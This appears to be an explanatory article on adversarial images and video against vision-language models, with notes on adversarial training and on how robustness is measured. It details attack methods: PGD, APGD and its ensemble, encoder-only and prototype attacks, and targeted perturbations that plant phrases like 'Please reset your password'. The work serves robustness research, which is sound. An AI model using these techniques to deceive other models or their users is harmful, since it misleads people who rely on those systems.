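# How far adversarial images and video degrade vision-language models, and how much adversarial training restores

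## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what an adversarial input is

A vision-language model takes an image or video together with a text prompt and produces text in reply. Many papers call it a "multimodal large language model". People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about documents, moderate online content and interpret medical scans. An adversarial input is an image or video that someone has made or altered to make the model fail at its task. In the most studied kind, the pixel changes are too small for a person to notice, yet the model describes something that is not in the picture. The most prominent defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on such inputs.

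### From pixels to text

Much of the research on defences uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, so it serves as the example here. Its input is an image of 336 × 336 pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. The model cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. A vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that also carries information about the rest of the image. The encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It produces 576 vectors in a 24 × 24 grid (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026).

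A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it works with vectors that stand for pieces of words. A projector converts one kind into the other. In the original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the projector was a single learned matrix $W$, so that $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, with $Z_v$ the encoder's output and $H_v$ the resulting visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 has a small two-layer network in its place, a change that *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) credits with better multimodal performance. The visual tokens go in front of the user's prompt, in the arrangement that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, and the language model processes the joined sequence. It then generates its answer one token at a time. Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models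 through the Lens of Intermediate Spectral Subspaces*, write the whole input to the language model compactly as

$$H_0 = [\,P(\phi(x));\ H_0^t\,]$$

where $x$ is the image, $\phi$ the vision encoder, $P$ the projector and $H_0^t$ the prompt.

Newer models keep the same three parts but change the details. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one visual token. The model also adds features from three levels of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model, a mechanism called DeepStack.

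In all these designs, the language model has no access to the pixels. If the visual tokens of a dog photograph come to resemble those of a cat photograph, the language model cannot check them against the image and will write fluently about a cat. An attacker can therefore ignore the language model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), Zini, Addad and Kapusta computed their perturbations through the vision encoder alone and still changed the text output.

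### Why a small pixel change moves the visual tokens so far

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation of how small changes to an input can have a large effect on a neural network. A unit in the network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker raises each input with a positive weight by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ and lowers each input with a negative weight by the same amount. Every change raises the sum, and with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the total increase is $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only $\varepsilon$.

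Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. A single LLaVA-1.5 patch has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 input values. If the weights were all the same size, a change matched to their signs would move the sum about 24 times (√588) as far as a typical random change. For the full image, with its 338,688 values, the factor would be nearly 600.

Real networks are not linear, though, and this account is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's central assumption, that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version, and found it false. The two lay in different linear regions, and the network was markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Rival explanations attribute the vulnerability to the shape of the boundaries between classes, or to features that predict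 the label well in ordinary data but become unreliable under tiny changes. Ramanaik and colleagues review half a dozen such theories before adding their own, and the question remains open.

*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) compared the internal vectors that LLaVA-1.5-7B computes for a clean image and for its adversarial version. The two sets start out nearly identical, diverge layer by layer through the vision encoder, and remain different in the language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) measured the gap where visual tokens leave the projector, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between clean and adversarial images averaged 0.53 for LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder and about 0.95 for an adversarially trained version.

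Chen and colleagues also tested how precisely a perturbation fits the model by sliding the finished adversarial image sideways, wrapping the pixels that fell off one edge round to the other. In their example, a slide of three pixels restored the correct answer, but a slide of fourteen did not. Fourteen pixels is one patch width, so every pixel keeps its position within a patch and is multiplied by the same weights. Most other shifts weakened the attack substantially, and the pattern also appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B. This is roughly what we would expect from Goodfellow's arithmetic, at least for the encoder's first layer.

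### Budget, goal and access

"Small" needs a number, and researchers usually supply it as a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ is the difference between the altered image and the original, the attacker must keep

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

which says that no single colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, hence the habit of writing budgets as fractions of 255. At 4/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 116 and 124, a change of at most 1.6% of the full range. At 1/255 it may go up one step, go down one step or stay put. The budget places no limit on how many values change, and an attacker normally alters a large share of them. Some attackers drop the limit altogether and accept a change that anyone can see.

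Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong output. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) perturbed a photograph of grazing horses by at most 1/255, and the model's caption described a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. A targeted attack aims at an output the attacker has chosen in advance. In the same study, targeted attacks made a model caption ordinary photographs with the words "Please reset your password". Targeted attacks tend to need much more computation. On 100 images at 1/255, ten optimisation steps of an untargeted attack heavily damaged the captions, while no targeted attack had succeeded after ten steps and 83% had succeeded after 5,000.

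The attacker's access to the model matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how its output would respond to a change in each pixel. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and tries it on the victim. This works to the extent that the two models process images alike, and it usually takes a larger budget, commonly 8/255 or 16/255. A white-box result at 4/255 is therefore weak evidence of what an outsider could do to a closed model at the same budget. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) state in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* that the budgets for their white-box attack exclude any extra perturbation needed to work on other models or survive image compression.

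### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial inputs that the trainer keeps recomputing against the model's current weights. In the notation of Malik and colleagues, lightly condensed:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, p,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the image, $p$ for the prompt and $y$ for the correct answer. The loss $L$ is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The inner maximum is an untargeted white-box attack, which searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation. Each training step includes an attack, so the procedure takes a lot of compute. Trainers can apply it to the vision encoder alone or to more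 of the model, and the choice matters a good deal.

Both the recomputing and the search for the worst case are essential. Goodfellow and colleagues compared versions of a handwritten-digit classifier on adversarial images. The error rate was 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. After training on images with random noise of the same strength, it was 86.2% or higher, depending on the type of noise.

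### What the model is supposed to get right

Saying that an adversarial image makes a model worse requires specifying what the model gets worse at. A task criterion is one checkable requirement on the model's output, such as naming the main object or stating that an absent object is not in the image. Alignment to task criteria is how well the output meets those requirements.

For example, Zhang and colleagues took a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps and perturbed it by at most 4/255 so that Qwen3-VL would mistake the dog for a cat. They then asked the model four questions, each in a new conversation so that no answer could influence another.

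| Question | What the task requires | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main object? | A dog | A cat |
| Describe the image in one short sentence. | The dog is the main subject | The cat is the main subject |
| Is there a cat in the image? | No | Yes |
| Is there a dog in the image? | Yes | No |

The attack succeeded under the study's strict standard, which requires the model to give the attacker's answer to all three questions other than the free description. But the model described a tabby cat lying on the stone steps from the dog image, so it would still have answered a fifth question about the setting correctly.

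Some answers fit neither of the two right-hand columns. In one of the study's video examples, the attacker tried to make the model see a film scene as someone peeling potatoes, and the model gave the main object as a banana. That answer is wrong, but it is also not what the attacker wanted. An attack's success rate is therefore separate from a model's loss of alignment to its criteria, and scoring rules differ in which of these they measure.

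The word "alignment" has two other common uses in this literature, one of which concerns the match between image vectors and text vectors. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of candidate descriptions ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and choosing the most similar. Papers call the images and text aligned when matching pairs lie close together. The first training stage of Qwen3-VL, which adjusts only the projector, is called "Vision-Language Alignment" in this sense. Adversarial inputs can break this match. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) presents a comparison in which CLIP's accuracy on a set of pet photographs fell from 87.4% to 1.0% at a budget of 1/255. Such damage often causes wrong answers in models built on CLIP, but a task criterion concerns the text that the user receives, not the vectors.

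The other use of "align" refers to a model's values, as when Schlarmann and Hein write that developers align models to prevent toxic or harmful output. A model fully aligned in this sense could still misidentify a dog as a cat.

### Early history

Research on adversarial images began with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a barely perceptible perturbation could make a deep network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. Transfer attacks rely on this second finding. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a one-step method for computing perturbations that was fast enough to make adversarial training practical.

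In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (May 2023), Zhao, Pang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on CLIP and similar surrogate models, limited to 8/255 per pixel, and tested them on several open vision-language models. They scored each reply by its similarity to the attacker's chosen text. Without any queries to the target model, the perturbed images raised that score from 0.417 to 0.522 for MiniGPT-4, but only from 0.388 to 0.400 for the original LLaVA. When the attackers could also query the target model repeatedly and refine the image, LLaVA's score reached 0.542.

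In August, Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model with nine billion parameters, using white-box access. They were concerned about honest users who come across manipulated images online. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the model's CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions, fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Human captions shuffled at random among the images score about 3. The password message appeared in 52% of captions at the smaller budget and in all of them at the larger.

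These models are now several generations old, but the weakness persists in newer ones. Chen and colleagues' white-box attack at 4/255 cut Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a standard set of questions about photographs from 80% to 15%.

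## How the drop is measured

Qwen3.5-4B falls from a clean score of 80% on unaltered images to a robust score of 15% on adversarial ones. The clean score depends mainly on the model and the test images, but the robust score also depends on how well the attack searches for adversarial images. A poor search can make a model seem more robust than it is.

### The procedure

An experimenter chooses a set of inputs, usually a few hundred images from a public dataset that already has human captions or answers, then runs the model on them and records the clean score. The experimenter then fixes a perturbation budget, uses an attack to compute an adversarial version of each image within that budget, and scores the model's new outputs by the same rule. The experimenter repeats these steps on the adversarially trained model with the same images, budget and attack.

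The repeat has to include the attack itself, because reusing images perturbed against the original model can make a defense look stronger than it is. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) replaced the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B with FARE, a version of CLIP that they had adversarially fine-tuned to stay close to the original CLIP's output. The new model's caption score was 105.3 on COCO images perturbed by up to 4/255 against the original model, but 40.9 when they recomputed the perturbations against the new model.

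Three quantities summarise the damage. With $S_{\text{clean}}$ and $S_{\text{rob}}$ for the clean and robust scores, the absolute drop $D$ and the relative drop $R$ are

$$D = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{rob}}, \qquad R = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{rob}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

The attack success rate counts outputs instead of averaging scores:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{output } i \text{ meets the attacker's condition}]$$

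Here $N$ is the number of adversarial inputs, and the bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the targeted attacks by Schlarmann and Hein, the condition was that the reply contain the attacker's caption word for word.

A fourth quantity, the share of the loss that training restores, follows from the same scores:

$$Q = \frac{S_{\text{rob}}^{\text{after}} - S_{\text{rob}}^{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{clean}}^{\text{before}} - S_{\text{rob}}^{\text{before}}}$$

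$Q = 1$ means the trained model does as well under attack as the original model did on clean images, and $Q = 0$ means it does only as well as the original did under attack.

### Scoring captions and answers

Captions need a score that tolerates different wordings, and the usual choice is CIDEr. As *CIDEr* (2014) defines it, the calculation starts by splitting the model's caption and several human captions of the same image into n-grams, which are runs of one or more consecutive words. An n-gram gets a high weight if it appears often in the captions of this image and a low weight if it appears in the captions of many other images. "Horses grazing" therefore counts for a lot and "in a" for very little. For n-grams of length $n$, the score of a caption $c$ is its average cosine similarity to the $m$ human captions $s_1, \dots, s_m$:

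$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(s_j)}{\|g_n(c)\|\,\|g_n(s_j)\|}$$

where $g_n(c)$ is the list of weights for the caption's n-grams. The final score combines several values of $n$. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted a variant, CIDEr-D, with two safeguards against gaming: a cap on the credit for matching n-grams and a penalty for captions of the wrong length.

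CIDEr is not a percentage and can exceed 100. Schlarmann and Hein give 155.1 as the best score on COCO as of 2023. The score also doesn't show which task criterion a caption failed. A caption that mistakes a dog on stone steps for a cat still earns credit for mentioning the steps, and a correct caption loses points for unusual wording.

Answers to questions about images are usually a word or two, so exact matching is practical. *VQA* (2015) collected ten human answers to every question and set the accuracy of a model's answer at

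$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

An answer that three people gave gets full marks, and an answer that one person gave gets a third of the marks. Before comparing answers, the scoring program converts them to lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles.

The rule is lenient on yes/no questions. If seven people answered "no" and three answered "yes", both answers get full marks. A model that always answered "yes" would score 71% on yes/no questions, according to *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of datasets and metrics. A model that cannot use the image at all can therefore still get a respectable score, so a relative drop that treats zero as the floor understates the damage.

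### APGD and APGD-Ensemble

A model's true robust score is the lowest score that any perturbation within the budget could cause. Nobody can try every perturbation, so an attack searches for a damaging one. If the attack misses the worst perturbation, the measured score is too high. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss, clips any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the result depends heavily on the step size and that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running PGD for longer adds little.

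Their replacement, APGD, adjusts its own step size $\eta$. It starts with large steps, $\eta = 2\varepsilon$, to explore the permitted range. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step $z$ and blends it with the previous movement:

$$z = P\big(x_k + \eta\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L(x_k)\big)$$
$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ iterations, $L$ is the loss and $P$ projects the image back into the budget. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising and the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged. After halving the step size, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, becoming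 more frequent as the search narrows. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

When both attacks used cross-entropy, the usual loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 defended image classifiers, but its average gain over the best variant was under one percentage point. Changing the loss sometimes made a much larger difference. One classifier had an accuracy of 89.5% under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under APGD with a loss that Croce and Hein designed. One known cause of such failed attacks is that the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as a model grows more confident. If the computer rounds the gradient to zero, the attack has no direction in which to change the image, so it stalls and the model looks robust.

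Croce and Hein combined two forms of APGD with two attacks of other kinds and retested 49 defended classifiers from published papers. Accuracy under these attacks was lower than the papers had reported for 48 of the classifiers, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases and more than thirty in eight.

Vision-language models add a complication, because an image has many correct captions. An untargeted attack makes one human caption improbable, but the model may describe the same scene in other words and keep its score. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore built a sequence of attacks, which Malik and colleagues call APGD-Ensemble. For captions it works as follows:

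1. Run APGD for 100 iterations against one of the five human captions. Use half precision, which stores numbers in 16 bits and is fast but coarse.
2. Score the model's new captions. Set aside every image whose CIDEr score is already below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on Flickr30k, another captioning dataset.
3. Repeat with each of the other human captions on the images that remain.
4. Attack the survivors again at single precision (32 bits), starting from the perturbation that had lowered the score most and using the same caption.

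For questions, the sequence uses the five most frequent human answers and sets an image aside only when its score reaches zero. It then adds targeted attacks that push the model to answer "Maybe" or "Word", which are almost never correct. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with standard CLIP on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 26.3% under plain APGD and 0% under the ensemble. The targeted attacks may explain the gap, because an attack that only drives the model away from "yes" can leave it with "no", which often earns credit too.

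The ensemble makes the most difference on defended models. Schlarmann and colleagues compared it with the older single attack on OpenFlamingo, using 200 COCO images at 2/255. With standard CLIP, the caption score was 5.7 under the single attack and 1.3 under the ensemble, so either attack would have revealed the model's weakness. With FARE, the scores were 67.9 and 30.4, respectively. Higher precision cannot explain this gap, because the single attack already ran at single precision. The ensemble was also faster, averaging 40 minutes against more than five hours, because it ran its slower steps only on images where the faster ones had failed.

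The number of iterations matters for the same reason. In the 100-image test by Schlarmann and Hein, OpenFlamingo's caption score was 73.9 after one iteration of APGD, 19.4 after 100 and 7.5 after 5,000. If a targeted attack stops early, a model that fails completely can look partly robust. At 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues made the undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B output their chosen sentences in 59% of cases after 500 iterations and in every case after 10,000.

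### One model under three attacks

Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with the standard CLIP encoder and with FARE, which they retrained at 336 pixels to match the model. The scores below are CIDEr averages over COCO and Flickr30k. The relative drops and the share restored are calculated with the formulas above.

| Test | Standard CLIP | Relative drop | FARE | Relative drop | Share restored |
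|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 100.34 | – | 87.56 | – | – |
| APGD, 4/255 | 9.58 | 90.5% | 55.00 | 37.2% | 50.0% |
| APGD, 8/255 | 5.06 | 95.0% | 38.98 | 55.5% | 35.6% |
| APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 | 1.09 | 98.9% | 13.03 | 85.1% | 12.0% |

Under attack, standard CLIP's captions are close to worthless in every row. FARE's results vary by row. It keeps nearly two thirds of its clean score under APGD at 4/255, which a reader could fairly call a partial success, but about one seventh under the ensemble at 8/255.

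The middle row separates the effect of the larger budget from that of the stronger attack. Doubling the budget while keeping plain APGD lowers FARE from 55.00 to 38.98, a loss of 29%. Switching from APGD to the ensemble at the same budget lowers it from 38.98 to 13.03, a loss of 67%. Most of the apparent robustness at 8/255 therefore came from using the weaker attack.

FARE was trained on perturbations of at most 4/255, so the last row alone is not a fair test of it. The original FARE study ran the ensemble at that budget on the earlier 224-pixel version of the encoder. The average score over the same two datasets fell from 82.0 to 31.9, a relative drop of 61%, compared with 37% under plain APGD at the same budget. The two figures come from different versions of FARE, but they suggest that even within its training budget FARE is considerably weaker than plain APGD indicates.

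### Sources of error

Attacks take a lot of computation, so both studies computed their robust scores on only 500 images per dataset. For question-answering accuracy, which runs from 0 to 100, this gives a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points, or a 95% interval of up to about 4.4 points either way. Testing two models on the same images removes part of this noise, but small differences still call for caution. When Malik and colleagues trained with one, three and five attack steps, their caption scores were 42.1, 43.5 and 42.7, differences that might be due to chance. Targeted attacks take even longer, so their samples are smaller. Schlarmann and colleagues report no successes against FARE in 150 attempts at 4/255, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

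Their clean scores, however, come from all available images, so each drop compares two different sets of images. LLaVA with FARE, for example, scored 105.3 on old adversarial images, higher than its clean score of 102.4. The attack is unlikely to have improved the captions. More likely, the 500 sampled images were slightly easier than the full set. An error of a few points hardly matters when the drop is sixty, but it could reverse the ranking of two similar defences.

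An attack's success rate can be a poor measure of the damage it does. The 150 failed attacks on FARE were meant to make it produce an exact sentence, but an untargeted attack at the same budget cut the model's COCO caption score by more than half. Zhang and colleagues' dog-to-cat type of attack on Qwen3-VL met their strict condition on 38.2% of image pairs at 4/255. On another 42.4%, the model confirmed that the attacker's object was present but failed at least one of the other two required questions. A single success rate would count these pairs as failures, along with those on which the attack had no effect.

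That study used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade free-form answers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check its judgements against human ones. Grading errors are less likely on the yes/no questions than when the model names the main object, because there the grader must accept synonyms but reject broader categories. The reference names came from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model under attack, which labelled the main subject of every clean image. The experiment thus measures how far an attack moves the model from its own labels for the clean images, which may not all be correct.

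A more serious problem arises when the attack is computed without taking a known defence into account. Some defences clean up each incoming image, or its vector, without changing the model's weights. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the common way to test them on CLIP, which is to compute the perturbation on the undefended model and then switch the defence on. The paper argues that real attackers can download CLIP but may not know what a company has added to it. That scenario is reasonable, but the result then depends partly on the defence being secret. Adversarially trained encoders normally don't have this advantage, because the attack is computed directly on their new weights.

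Rankings that mix the two kinds of defence can therefore mislead. In the survey by Fu and Zhang, the training-free defences COLA and TTC have accuracies of 77.2% and 57.9% on adversarial pet photographs, while FARE has 31.1%. The attack was a mild one, ten steps of PGD at 1/255, which *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) also uses to compare defences. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) found that TTC gives only limited robustness against an attack with 100 steps and a larger budget, and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing training-free defences degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. But *ATAC* (2025) claims some robustness even against attacks designed around its own method.

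Malik and colleagues found the same problem with LLaVA. Earlier work had found that a prompt warning the model about manipulated images made it more robust, but under APGD-Ensemble the benefit almost disappeared for models with standard CLIP. Adding random noise to each image before the model processed it worked better, raising near-zero scores to the level of adversarially trained models, even when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies. The noise did not protect against attackers with full knowledge of the defence, and Malik and colleagues recommend it only when the attacker lacks that knowledge.

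Models with different clean scores are hard to compare by their drops, because a model with a lower clean score has fewer points to lose. Malik and colleagues also tested LLaVA with a small encoder adversarially trained only to classify images. Its average caption score fell from 54.33 to 36.55 under APGD at 4/255, a relative drop of 32.7%. FARE had a larger relative drop, 37.2%, even though its captions were better both on clean images and under attack. The share restored, which measures both against the original model, ranks them correctly, with 50% for FARE and 30% for the small encoder.

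## How adversarial images are computed, and how far undefended models fall

PGD and APGD can raise or lower any loss the attacker chooses. Published attacks on vision-language models mostly use one of three losses, which measure how likely the model is to reply with a certain text, how far the vision encoder's output is from its output for the clean image, or how close it is to the output for some other image. The choice of loss determines how much of the model the attacker needs, how long the attack takes, and whether it could work against a model whose weights are secret.

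### Forcing or suppressing a text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

$$L_{\text{text}}(\delta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr\big(y_i \mid y_{<i},\ x+\delta,\ p\big)$$

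where $x$ is the image, $\delta$ the perturbation and $p$ the prompt. An untargeted attacker sets $y$ to a correct caption or answer and raises the loss, which makes the correct text improbable. A targeted attacker sets $y$ to the desired text, such as "Please reset your password", and lowers it. APGD-Ensemble uses this loss throughout.

Because this loss is computed on the words the user will read, it suits measuring a model's worst case. It is also the most demanding of the three, since the attacker needs every weight in the model, the prompt and the text $y$, and each step computes gradients through the language model as well as the encoder. The resulting perturbations are also tied to their task. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested APGD perturbations computed for captioning on question answering, and the reverse, at a budget of 4/255. Neither set did much damage outside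 its own task.

### Pushing the features away from the clean image

The second loss ignores the text. It compares the encoder's patch vectors for the altered image with those for the clean one, and the attacker makes them as dissimilar as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(\phi(x)_j,\ \phi(x+\delta)_j\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the vision encoder and $N$ is the number of patches. The attacker needs the encoder's weights and the image, but no prompt, correct answer or language model. Papers call this a "gray-box" attack. The search cannot start from the clean image, because the similarity is at its maximum there and the gradient is zero. Zini, Addad and Kapusta, in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, therefore first add random noise of about a millionth of the pixel range.

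Will a change in the encoder's output survive the projector? For the original LLaVA, whose projector is a single matrix $W$, Mei and colleagues give a short proof that it must:

$$\|\Delta H_v\| \ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta Z_v\|$$

The number $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ can scale a vector's length. If it is above zero, the projector cannot cancel the change. The bound applies only to a linear projector, so it does not cover the two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. It also guarantees only that the visual tokens move, and the answer may stay the same. The evidence that the attack works therefore comes from experiments.

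In those experiments, the choice of loss greatly affected the attack's strength. Earlier encoder attacks targeted CLIP's class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image, even though LLaVA's language model does not receive it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 2/255, such an attack lowered the COCO caption score from 115.5 to 43.6, while an attack on the patch vectors lowered it to 10.8. Attacking both at once lowered it only to 22.0. Replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance gave 46.9. Mei and colleagues suspect that a Euclidean loss concentrates the change in a few dimensions, to which the projector may be insensitive.

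"As far away as possible" is also a vague instruction, since there are many ways to be far away. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, found that a search without a direction spends most of its effort on a few patches and damages only some of the image's attributes. Their remedy is to give the search somewhere to go. They sort the encoder's output for 3,000 COCO photographs into 20 clusters, average each cluster into a "prototype", and pick the prototype least similar to the clean image. The loss then rewards similarity to the prototype $q$ as well as distance from the clean features:

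$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\Big[-\cos\big(\phi(x)_j,\phi(x+\delta)_j\big) + \lambda\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta)_j,\ q_j\big)\Big]$$

The weights $w_j$ are larger for patches that receive more attention from the encoder's class token. The attack recalculates them after 50 steps, because the perturbation shifts the attention, and then runs for another 100 steps. At 4/255 and with 150 steps in both cases, these additions raised the relative drop on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, from 77.9% to 86.3%. On COCO captions the increase was under two points, because the attack had already removed most of the score without them.

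### Matching another image

The third loss replaces "away" with a destination. The attacker picks a target image, say an ambulance, and moves the features of the source image, say a tank, towards it:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ D\big(\phi(x+\delta),\ \phi(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

where $D$ is a distance such as the mean squared error or one minus the cosine similarity. Again the attacker needs only an encoder. Unlike the text loss, this one cannot dictate the model's wording, but it can lead the model to describe an ambulance in whatever words it likes, and in answer to many different prompts. An attacker can compare the two images through one summary vector each, through groups of patches, or visual token by visual token.

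| Objective | What the attacker needs | What each step computes through |
|---|---|---|
| Force or suppress a text | All weights, the prompt, the text | Encoder, projector and language model |
| Push features away | Encoder weights | Encoder |
| Match a target image | Encoder weights, a target image | Encoder |

Computing an attack through the vision encoder alone, without the language model, can take much less memory and time. According to Zini and colleagues, the encoder holds 18% of the parameters in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 1.6% in FastVLM-7B and 0.9% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. On an H100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, attacking the encoder alone used 13–16% of the memory, compared with 44–47% for the full model. Computing an adversarial image for Qwen2.5-VL through the encoder took about 100 seconds, whereas optimisation through the full model had not succeeded after more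 than 20 minutes.

Mei and colleagues report the time needed to attack whole datasets, estimated from a subset for the slower attacks. For COCO captions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain APGD takes 25.5 hours, the ensemble 41.9 and the encoder attack 8.5. Their headline figure, that the encoder attack is eight times faster than the ensemble, comes from a variant with half the steps and twice the perturbation budget. At 100 steps and 4/255, it is about five times faster. Caption scores after the attacks were 13.1 for APGD, 3.1 for the ensemble and 7.1 for the encoder attack, so the encoder attack harmed captions more than APGD through the whole model, despite being faster.

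### LLaVA and OpenFlamingo under encoder attacks

VEAttack, which targets patch vectors, and its prototype-based successor, PA-Attack, were both tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 500 samples per dataset. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture, with F1 scores from 0 to 100.

| Dataset (score) | Clean | VEAttack, 2/255 | VEAttack, 4/255 | PA-Attack, 2/255 | PA-Attack, 4/255 |
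|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 10.7 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| TextVQA (accuracy) | 37.1 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| VQAv2 (accuracy) | 74.5 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
| POPE (F1) | 84.5 | 47.5 | 42.8 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

Caption quality already collapses at the smaller budget. A larger language model does not help. LLaVA-1.5-13B starts with a slightly higher COCO score of 119.2, and PA-Attack lowers it to 3.9 at 4/255. OpenFlamingo, with nine billion parameters, falls from 79.7 to 3.6.

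VQAv2 accuracy stays above 30%, but this is weak evidence that the model still gets much information from the image. An attack on the encoder doesn't use the correct answer, so it can't steer the model away from a lucky guess. APGD-Ensemble can, and it reduced the same model's accuracy to zero, though at 8/255. Mei and colleagues offer a different explanation. LLaVA's output tokens attend more to the words of the prompt when it answers a question than when it captions an image (0.47 against 0.35 on average), and less to the image (0.08 against 0.10). Both effects may contribute.

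In the POPE row, PA-Attack does slightly less damage at 4/255 than at 2/255. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so a perfect search for the lowest score would do at least as much damage at 4/255. But these searches optimise features, which are only loosely related to the score.

The table leaves out weaker attacks. One of them, an older encoder attack called MIX.Attack, left LLaVA-1.5-7B with a COCO score of 67.5 at 2/255, more than half its clean score.

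### Four newer models at larger budgets

Zini and colleagues attacked four small open models using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 50 optimisation steps. They express budgets as fractions of the full pixel range, so 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255, far more than in the LLaVA tests. Each model described the altered image in one sentence, and a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, compared the descriptions. An untargeted attack counted as a success if the main idea differed from that of the clean image's description. A targeted attack counted as a success if the description was close to that of a randomly chosen target image. The percentages are averages over four runs.

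| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.20 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.20 |
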